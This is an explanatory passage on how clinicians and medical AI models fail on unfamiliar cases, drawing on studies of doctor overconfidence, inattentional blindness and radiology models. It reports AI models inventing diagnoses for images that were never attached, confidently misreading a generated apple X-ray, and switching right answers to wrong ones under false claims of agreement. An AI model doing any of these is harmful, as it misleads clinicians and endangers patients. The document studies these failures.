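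Suppose two surgeons have each removed a thousand gallbladders, and both are fast and safe on ordinary patients. If a patient's bile duct runs in an unusual place, the routine expert may try to apply the usual steps, while the adaptive expert understands what each step is for and can reorder them or choose a different approach. Redesigning every ordinary operation would also be dangerous. *Combining adaptive expertise and (critically) reflective practice* describes later work that treats adaptive expertise as a balance, where too much innovation is as much of a problem as too much efficiency.

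By this standard, a fixed classifier is an extreme case of routine expertise. It may be faster and more consistent than any person on familiar films, but it can't work out a new method while a patient waits. Its developers can adapt it, but only after someone notices the problem and collects suitable films.

It is less clear how many doctors are adaptive experts. *Measuring adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in (becoming) healthcare professionals* reviews ways to measure this quality in health workers and students. A good doctor can adapt to an unfamiliar case, but a hospital shouldn't assume that whoever is on duty can.

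### Graceful extensibility

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, applies a related idea to whole organisations. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its boundaries. This is more demanding than graceful degradation. A hospital that cancels routine operations in an orderly way during an emergency is degrading gracefully. If it also turns a meeting room into a treatment area and has surgeons do work they don't normally do, it is showing graceful extensibility.

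Woods calls a system saturated when current demands have used up its ability to respond. His working definition of brittleness is having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. By this definition, a system can be brittle even if its detector is perfectly accurate. The radiologists who had time for 100 flagged films a day were saturated when the new scanner sent them 475.

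He describes three ways for such systems to break down:

- Decompensation means that problems grow faster than the response. Waymo's queue of driverless cars waiting for remote staff is an example.
- People can also work at cross-purposes, with each group meeting its own goals and making another group's job harder. A radiology department that cleared its queue by sending every uncertain patient back to the emergency department would be doing this.
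- An organisation can get stuck in an outdated approach and explain away the evidence against it. Woods cites NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, studied how hospitals stretched their capacity after coloured cornstarch exploded at a water park in Taiwan on 27 June 2015. The explosion injured 499 people, most of whom had serious burns. Within six hours, the injured had reached 36 hospitals.

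The nearest of the four hospitals in the study, a branch of Mackay Memorial Hospital, already had 43 patients in an emergency department with 32 places. The first seven burn patients arrived before the staff had clear news of the disaster. Over the next two hours or so, the number of patients rose by an average of five every 15 minutes, to a peak of 88. Staff opened shower rooms so that people with milder burns could cool their own wounds, and treated others in the triage area before they entered the main department. A young doctor from outside the department realised that burn ointment would run out and ordered more from suppliers. The hospital took about 50 minutes to get control of its staffing and space.

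Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists. One of its vice-presidents saw an early news report and anticipated the rush, and the head of surgery took charge of the burn patients.

Fifteen of the 499 patients died (3%), a rate that Chuang and colleagues call remarkable by international standards. They consider improvisation the key, since the hospitals' emergency plans hadn't fully covered the situation. The counts come from hospital records, but the explanation is an interpretation based largely on later interviews. The patients' average age was 23, which probably helped, and nobody can know how many would have died if the staff had kept to the plan.

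Woods also points out that people often hide a system's brittleness by compensating for it. Managers may then see no need for the spare capacity that makes this possible and cut it. A hospital whose model works well on ordinary films could make this mistake by keeping only enough radiologists for the ordinary workload. It would then lose the people who could respond when the films changed.

### Confidence on hard cases

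All these theories describe doctors at their best, and in each of them the doctor must first notice that a case is difficult. Meyer and colleagues (2013) tested whether doctors do this by giving 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, starting with the patient's history and physical examination, and at each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

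The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases right but only 5.8% of the harder ones, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. These ratings aren't strictly probabilities, but if we read 6.4 as 64%, the doctors overestimated their accuracy on the harder cases by 58 percentage points. Hein and colleagues found similar overconfidence when they gave letters to a network trained only on digits.

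More confident doctors requested fewer additional tests. The doctors asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but *Bold and Wrong* reports that they generally didn't seek more tests or consultations.

The 5.8% comes from only two harder cases, and other cases would have given a different figure. The doctors also had no real patient to question or examine again. But clinicians other than these internists can also be overconfident on a misleading case. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* used seven cases, and the table shows the ones that the most and the fewest participants got right.

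| Cases | Answers that were right | Average confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Internists, easier | 55% | 7.2 |
| Internists, harder | 6% | 6.4 |
| Oral cancer, most often right | 70% | 7.2 |
| Oral cancer, least often right | 35% | 6.3 |

The participants were slightly less confident (6.1) about another oral case, even though 54% of them got it right. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to which case was most deceptive.

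In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a study of trainee doctors, a trainee's average confidence explained only about 3% of the variation in average accuracy, so confident trainees were hardly more accurate than the others. But the trainees found the cases they got wrong more complex than the ones they got right, and put more effort into them. They seem to have had some sense of the difficulty but didn't reliably act on it. They wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that chance could explain.

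Real emergency departments show a similar gap between uncertainty and action. Doctors there can leave a diagnosis open by recording something unspecific, an option most classifiers lack. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* found that patients with unspecific diagnoses had used about as many diagnostic resources as patients with specific ones. This surprised the researchers, because emergency doctors tend to order more tests when they are uncertain. The doctors may have been less uncertain than they should have been, or they may have already done every test useful in an emergency department and left the rest to somebody else.

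Doctors can ask a colleague, order a test or refer the patient, which gives them an advantage over a model that can't, but only if they doubt their own diagnosis. A doctor who feels sure may do none of these things. A patient with a rare disease can go years without the right diagnosis this way, because each new doctor may recognise a common disease in the symptoms and look no further.

### The gorilla in the scan

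Doctors can also miss something plainly visible. Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, which are small growths. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them looked directly at it.

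This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task. The search task seems to affect what people notice. In laboratory tests, people following black shapes notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one. The gorilla may therefore have been harder to notice because it was dark and the nodules were bright. Anthony and colleagues found a similar bias in OOD detectors.

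Radiologists looking for one kind of abnormality can miss others that matter to patients. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study by Williams and colleagues in which 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in seven chest scans. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) did not report the mass, and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans the radiologists read each week predicted who would notice these abnormalities.

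Hults and colleagues warn that many such studies are weak evidence for inattentional blindness in the strict sense. Radiologists know that scans can contain incidental findings, so a breast mass isn't completely unexpected. Anyone who spotted the lymph nodes may also have started to look for other things. The reason a cancer goes unreported could affect the remedy. Tests of attention and memory predict performance on many search tasks, but they barely predict who will notice a completely unexpected object, so a hospital can't solve the problem by hiring radiologists who do well on such tests. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer with a different goal, who might expect what the first reader didn't.

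More expertise isn't a simple remedy either. The radiologists did slightly better than the 25 people without medical training, who all missed the gorilla. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a 2023 paper, argues that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and experience made little difference.

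Equipment that directs attention can make clinicians more likely to miss unexpected problems. In one test on model cadavers, surgeons and trainees steered a camera with or without an overlay showing the outlines of internal structures. Those with the overlay steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either a loose screw or an optic nerve in a dangerous position, compared with 12 of 17 without it. A later study with 73 surgeons and trainees found no such effect, perhaps because participants only watched a video and didn't handle the equipment.

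A few words can change what clinicians look for, which is one clear advantage they have over a pneumonia model that nobody can redirect this way. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60.

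### People and networks on the same blurred mammograms

Comparing separate studies of doctors and models is risky because the cases differ. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested both on the same altered images. They blurred 720 mammogram examinations by up to eight different amounts, removing progressively more fine detail. Ten radiologists and five neural networks then classified each breast as containing a cancer or not.

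A radiologist who has seen an examination once may remember it, so each radiologist read each examination only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur. The networks read every examination at every level. To fill in the gaps and separate the effect of blur from everything else, the team modelled the chance that a reader would call a breast cancerous as

σ(b + μ + γ + ν),

where σ is the same formula that turns the X-ray model's total into a score. The term b depends on the kind of abnormality, μ on the examination, ν on the reader and γ on the amount of blur. Suppose the terms add up to 1.5 for a sharp image, which gives an 82% chance. If blurring changes γ from 0 to −1, the total falls to 0.5 and the chance to 62%.

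The effect of blurring depended on the kind of cancer. Some cancers show up as microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium. Blurring these made both the radiologists and the networks less confident and less able to tell cancers from other cases. For cancers that appear as larger changes in soft tissue, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists, but the networks got worse.

The networks therefore relied on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need. To find out where this detail was, the team asked seven radiologists to mark up to three suspicious regions in each image from 120 of the examinations. For soft-tissue cancers, blurring everything outside those regions harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. Much of the detail the networks used was in tissue the radiologists hadn't found suspicious.

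New networks trained on blurred images separated soft-tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks did on sharp images, so they didn't need the fine detail that blurring removes to identify these cancers. Blur also reduced their performance on microcalcifications less than it reduced the radiologists' performance. A network's weakness on unfamiliar images can therefore come more from its training data than from any fixed limit of such networks. But developers can train a network only for kinds of blur they have thought of.

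The experiment included only 30 cases of soft-tissue cancer, so it could have missed a small effect on the radiologists. Makino and colleagues deliberately compared each group only with its own performance on sharp images, so they didn't test which group was more accurate overall. The difference between radiologists and networks disappeared when they combined the two kinds of cancer, and reporting only the average would have hidden it. Because blur is a covariate shift, the experiment doesn't show how radiologists and networks would compare on a disease that neither had seen before.

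### Comparing the two kinds of failure

The table separates the differences that researchers have measured from those that rest mainly on argument.

| | Clinician | Fixed classifier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | Anatomy, causes of disease, the patient's story | Patterns in the training data | Clear from how each works, but the benefit in unfamiliar cases is mostly argued |
| More information | Can ask for it, but often doesn't | Can't ask | Measured for doctors, true of models by design |
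| Warning signs | Confidence falls too little | Confidence falls too little | Measured, but in separate studies |
| Errors shared between sites | Partly | Wherever the films look alike | Mostly argued |
| Who answers for an error | A named professional | Manufacturer, hospital and doctor | Argued |

Background knowledge should help most when a familiar sign has an unfamiliar cause. Makino and colleagues note that radiologists use features with a physiological basis, so these should still work on another scanner. But a doctor who knows about a disease won't always think of it. Hults and colleagues mention a patient who died of lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, after doctors had diagnosed tuberculosis, possibly because the cancerous cells looked like a typical case of tuberculosis. Those doctors had surely heard of lymphoma. A doctor could misread the woman's tumour in the same way,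 but can revise the diagnosis when treatment fails.

Hospitals that use the same model share its errors. Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with a tumour like the woman's. If each hospital's doctor has an independent 30% chance of missing it, about 70 patients will get the right diagnosis, and the number will usually be between 60 and 80. If all 100 hospitals use the same model and the films are nearly identical, the model will miss either all of the tumours or none. A model that misses 30% of tumour types has the same average record as the doctors, but it misses those types at every hospital, so no hospital has a correct result that could alert the others.

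Real errors fall between these extremes. The same software can fail at some sites and work at others, as the first Epic sepsis model did. Doctors' errors aren't independent either, because doctors read the same textbooks and are misled by the same signs. In one study that Hults and colleagues cite, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who were looking for a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a piece of metal.

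This also limits how much a second opinion can help. If 66% of radiologists miss a breast mass, two independent readers will both miss it about 44% of the time. On Meyer and colleagues' harder cases, two independent doctors would both be wrong about 89% of the time, and more often if the same detail misled them both. A second reader may still correct the first, whereas rerunning the same fixed model on the same film normally gives the same answer.

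Responsibility for a missed tumour is harder to compare between doctors and models. A doctor can be asked to explain the decision and can lose their licence. If a hospital lets a model clear the film without a human reader, the manufacturer can point to the warning about other diseases, and the hospital can point to the device's authorisation. The patient may have trouble finding out who should have caught the error. Clearer responsibility gives somebody a reason to investigate, though it doesn't make a doctor's diagnosis more accurate. Investigating a model's error can achieve more, because a correction to the software can reach every hospital that uses it, while a doctor who learns from a mistake may tell only a few colleagues.

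## Whether broader medical models still have such limits

Developers are now building models that can do some of the things a fixed classifier can't. Some are trained on millions of X-rays and their written reports. Others are general chatbots, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, trained on a wide range of text and images. This broader training lets the models handle far more kinds of input, but tests in 2025 and 2026 found that they still failed without warning on some inputs outside that range.

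### An open vocabulary

These models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the softmax formula still turns totals into shares, but over tens of thousands of tokens instead of two or three diseases. The model can therefore name a disease that has no label of its own. It can also describe a white patch without naming a cause, or write that it can't tell.

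This freedom makes confidence harder to measure. Suppose a model would write "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.4, and "lung cancer", "tumour" and "malignant mass" with a probability of 0.2 each. The last three all mean cancer, so cancer has a total probability of 0.6, but software that displays only the single most likely answer would show pneumonia. Developers have to group answers by meaning or find some other signal of confidence.

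*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology model from Harrison.ai. The model was trained on about 6.5 million imaging studies and answers written questions about mammograms and X-rays of the chest, bones and abdomen. The team added examples of uncommon findings so that training wouldn't favour the common ones. A hand X-ray, which is far-OOD for the pneumonia model, is routine for this one.

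One example in the July 2026 report resembles the case of the woman with the tumour. The model described a mass in the left upper lung on a chest film as "suspicious for malignancy". The pneumonia model could not have given that answer, whatever score it produced. But the company chose this single film, so it doesn't show how often the model would mistake a tumour for pneumonia.

Mall and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the previous version, done in 2025 by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology. Reviewers rated that version's draft reports clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. No regulator has cleared either version for clinical use.

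### An old hand and an apple

Harrison.Rad 1.5 also attaches a confidence score to each answer. The score depends on the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Widely spread attention, disagreement between the model's parallel attention units, and erratic changes in the size of its internal features from layer to layer all lower the score. The team combines these three signals into an uncertainty value and subtracts it from 1 to get the confidence score. Some tokens attract attention regardless of their meaning, which inflates the score, so the team removes them and recalculates.

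The corrected confidence was between 0.79 and 0.82 on two ordinary cases, a lung mass and a broken ankle, and 0.76 on an X-ray of a hand, one of the first X-rays ever taken. (The report dates the film to 1895, but its image credit is for an 1896 X-ray of Albert von Kölliker's hand.) Mall and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the score is sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

The evidence for this is weak. The team also asked an unusual question about the hand, so the question, rather than the image, could have lowered the score. The drop is also small, and a hospital would need to know how much the score varies on ordinary films. Suppose the score on those films averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A threshold of 0.77 would catch the hand, but it would also flag about 16% of ordinary films.

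In a second test, the team used an image generator to make a realistic X-ray of an apple inside a human chest. The model accepted the picture as a real X-ray and identified the apple as a left breast prosthesis. Its confidence was high, and it gave the same answer when the team challenged it.

Mall and colleagues call the error reasonable, because an apple and a prosthesis look alike on an X-ray. The COVID-19 detector made the same kind of error when it labelled tuberculosis as COVID-19, although Harrison.Rad 1.5 had far more possible answers. The apple example would not occur in a real patient, but a rare tumour can resemble a common one just as closely.

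The areas the model highlights with its answers don't solve this. In the apple test, they correctly marked the apple. On a public collection of chest X-rays, the model's attention fell on the relevant region in 90.2% of cases, but only 61.2% of its answers were right. A radiologist still has to check the diagnosis even when the highlight is in the right place.

The team acknowledges that no confidence signal can fully prevent errors like the one with the apple. Harrison.ai still puts a detector in front of its broad model to reject inputs it identifies as out-of-distribution (OOD), but such a detector would have the usual difficulty with near-OOD inputs.

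### Diagnoses with no image

A more basic failure occurs when the image never reaches the model, for example because hospital software sends the patient's details without the scan. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, tested this by asking Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to describe a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a mole and give a final diagnosis. The prompts stated that one image was attached, but none was. Most also gave the patient's age, sex and race.

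The models gave 11,700 responses. Vohra told The National that about 82% were refusals and the other 18% contained an invented diagnosis. The share with an invented diagnosis varied widely by model. The rates in the paper work out to roughly 48% for GPT-5.4, 4% for Claude and under 1% for Gemini, so GPT-5.4 produced about nine in ten of the invented diagnoses.

The diagnosis depended heavily on how the prompt described the patient. For 32-year-old Black patients, 77% of GPT-5.4's answers to the chest X-ray question were sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Claude never gave a diagnosis for a mole when the prompt didn't describe the patient, but it answered melanoma in 94 of 100 responses about a 65-year-old white man. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", all 100 responses were refusals, so a hospital that had tested only the second wording would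 have thought the model safe.

Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, and melanoma is more common in older white men. The models may have learned these real differences in disease rates, or they may have learned biased descriptions, and Vohra's experiment can't separate the two. Even a real difference in rates can't justify a diagnosis from an image that doesn't exist, since most older white men who ask about a mole don't have melanoma.

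The warning sometimes appeared in a field that software might not read. Vohra required each response to have separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the reasoning mentioned that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained a disease. A doctor who read the whole response would see the problem, but a program that copied only the diagnosis into the patient's record would omit the warning, making the failure silent.

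The required format and the false statement about an attachment may have made the models more likely to answer, so the 18% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in hospitals. This failure is one of the easiest to prevent, because ordinary software can check that a file is attached before calling the model.

### When the image is there but hardly matters

Checking that an image file is present doesn't ensure that the model uses it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered yes whatever the image showed. Four others did use the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the team swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer.

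A medical model that received only the text of the questions scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that also received the X-rays. On questions that needed the image, the best image model beat the text-only one by 10.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. So these models can gain something from an X-ray, but a good score on such a test may come largely from the wording of the questions, which is a form of shortcut learning like the reliance on letter markers.

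A doctor might try to expose an unsupported answer by questioning it. Mall and colleagues take their model's steady confidence when challenged as a sign that its certainty is genuine, but its answer about the apple was just as steady. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested the idea on 60 questions from an Italian state medical examination, comparing responses to the real images with responses to blank ones.

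| Challenge to the model's answer | Answers changed, real image | Answers changed, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt with no reason given | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| False claim that others agree on another answer | 94.4% | 98.1% |

When questioned, the model was not clearly more likely to change answers based on a blank image than answers based on a real one. When the doubt came without an explanation, it changed the blank-image answers slightly less often. Of the 100 changes that affected whether an answer was right, 99 made a right answer wrong and one corrected a wrong answer.

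The model noted the blank image in 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer only 4 to 6 of them.

### A stress test and its age

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), a preprint from Microsoft Research, reports related problems in leading models on several medical tests. The models often guessed the right answer even after the researchers removed key information, yet small changes to a prompt could change their answers. They also produced convincing but flawed explanations. The preprint calls this brittleness and argues that high scores on popular medical tests don't show that a model is ready for patients.

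A later version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 under the title *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, with a different set of models. Papers like this face the objection that their models are out of date before anyone reads the results. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, the physician Vinay Prasad called another *Nature Medicine* paper published that month "already obsolete". Its researchers had last tested the products in February.

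Prasad is right that a ranking of products can go out of date within months. A finding about how models fail may last longer, but somebody has to check by repeating the test on newer models. Vohra's results show why, since three models from the same period failed at very different rates on the same prompts. A hospital that uses a newer model can't assume that its failure rate will match GPT-5.4's or Gemini's.

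### Whether the models say "I don't know"

A language model can write "I don't know" without a developer adding a special label for it, but whether it does so when it should depends on its training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no definite answer because, for example, they had false premises or left out necessary details.

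Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at this on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training was concentrated. This is surprising because a model that works through a problem in steps has more chances to notice that something is missing.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that reasoning models had internal signals of whether a question could be answered, but often failed to express this in their answers. If that is right, developers may be able to fix much of the problem with better training. But those signals concern faults in the question itself. When an X-ray shows an unfamiliar tumour, the question can be answered, but the model may have no similar signal if its features don't separate the tumour from pneumonia.

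The way developers score models probably contributes. If a right answer gets one point and everything else gets zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" gets none. A model trained to maximise that score should never decline to answer.

RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India, uses a different scoring system, which The Decoder describes in *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A model rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 4. A confident right answer earns 10 points, a confident wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum over 200 cases is 2,000 points.

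Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 110 right. It scores 1,100 − 900 = 200. A second model answers only 120 cases, also with full confidence, and gets 90 right, so it scores 900 − 300 = 600. The second model makes fewer correct diagnoses but scores three times as much, because it leaves 80 cases to somebody else.

The test covered 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, both released in mid-2026. Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The strongest models were nearly as accurate as the radiologists, so confident wrong answers accounted for much of the gap in scores. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

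These results are newer than AbstentionBench's and more encouraging in one respect. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases to hand to a radiologist, and Meta had recently cut the model's rate of false statements nearly in half by having it decline more often. So developers can improve this behaviour if they try. The models trained specifically for medicine did badly, so training on more medical images doesn't by itself teach a model when to defer. Models whose weights anyone can download also did badly. Both groups answered nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

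The scoring is also fairly lenient towards guessing. A fully confident answer is worth giving whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, because a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains. When a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra reading, as in the earlier example of Chow's rule, a model should defer much more often than this test rewards.

### Asking for another test

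A model that is unsure could also ask for more information, as a doctor would. Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, organises a language model's work on a case into steps. It starts from a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, and updates its list of possible diagnoses after each result.

The Decoder's *Microsoft’s MAI-DxO boosts AI diagnostic accuracy and cuts costs* describes the first version of the orchestrator, from 2025. One language model fills several roles, including listing the likely diagnoses, choosing tests and presenting the case against the leading diagnosis. In one case, a model without the orchestrator treated antibiotic poisoning as the likely cause, ordered $3,431 of tests and got the diagnosis wrong. With the orchestrator, the model's questions covered exposure to toxins, and it found that the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser,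 at a cost of $795.

Microsoft published the current version in *Science* on 22 October 2026. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that researchers tested the system on more than 300 unusual and confusing cases, and that general physicians worked on such cases using textbooks and the internet. Inc. Russia reports that the system got 83% right and the doctors 36%. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) gives 80.3% for the system and 46.8% for the doctors on a second set of cases, from emergency departments.

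These differences are large, and a general physician might never have seen many of the diseases. Broad training clearly helps with rare diseases that somebody has described in writing. The next table, with figures from Inc. Russia, shows how much of the accuracy on the unusual cases came from the language models and how much from the orchestrator.

| Language model | Alone | With the orchestrator |
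|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | nearly 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |

The orchestrator helped all three and cut GPT-5's estimated cost per case from about $8,400 to about $5,400. But GPT-5 without it was already far more accurate than the doctors. On the emergency cases, the orchestrator made no noticeable difference to either GPT model.

### What the simulated cases leave out

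The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and the study included neither. Doctors' scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors got 19.9% of the cases right, a little over half the rate of the doctors in the published study. A doctor who would normally refer the patient also gets no credit for doing so if the score counts only final diagnoses.

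The cases came from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Decoder's article on the 2025 version, they included no healthy patients and no harmless conditions. Testing a system only on people with serious, unusual diseases doesn't measure how often it would diagnose one in somebody with a cold. Among patients like that, most of its alarms could be false, as in the screening clinic.

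Some of the test results were also artificial, because a second language model supplied the answers and made up a plausible result whenever the system ordered a test that the original doctors hadn't done. All the information arrived as text, and a person had already interpreted any scans in the original report, so this didn't test whether the system could recognize an unfamiliar image. The experiment shows that such a system can reason well about rare diseases from good information, but not that it can detect misleading information.

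Other research suggests that the early steps of a diagnosis are harder for language models than the last one. Mass General Brigham describes a study in which 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did consistently badly at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. This matters most in unfamiliar cases, because nobody orders a test for a disease that isn't on the list. The orchestrator has a separate role for keeping the list, which may help with this and could be one reason the orchestrator helped the weaker model so much.

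Asking for more information can also do harm if it means a test the patient doesn't need. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026) reports on a study in which researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit wrote 225 cases based on recommendations against unnecessary care. The cases paired patients who didn't need a test with similar patients who did. For example, a young man whose back hurts after lifting furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with new back pain at night and a history of breast cancer may.

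Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and wrongly withheld necessary care in 0.6%. This imbalance makes sense if missing a disease is much worse than an extra test. The errors were concentrated in a few situations, such as ultrasound for small lumps in the thyroid, where two American medical organisations disagree. In these disputed situations, one model recommended an unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A patient who consulted only one of them could not know this. The cases were standardised single questions, so longer conversations with anxious patients could produce different results.

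Studies with real patients have begun. Inc. Russia reports that in October 2026 Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study of Google's AMIE system in urgent care visits, with doctors watching the conversations live. Microsoft plans to test its orchestrator at the same hospital. Patients will receive their usual care, and researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions for those who agree. These patients should include some with minor illnesses and some who go home without a firm diagnosis, which would let researchers see how often the system recommends unnecessary tests or treatment.
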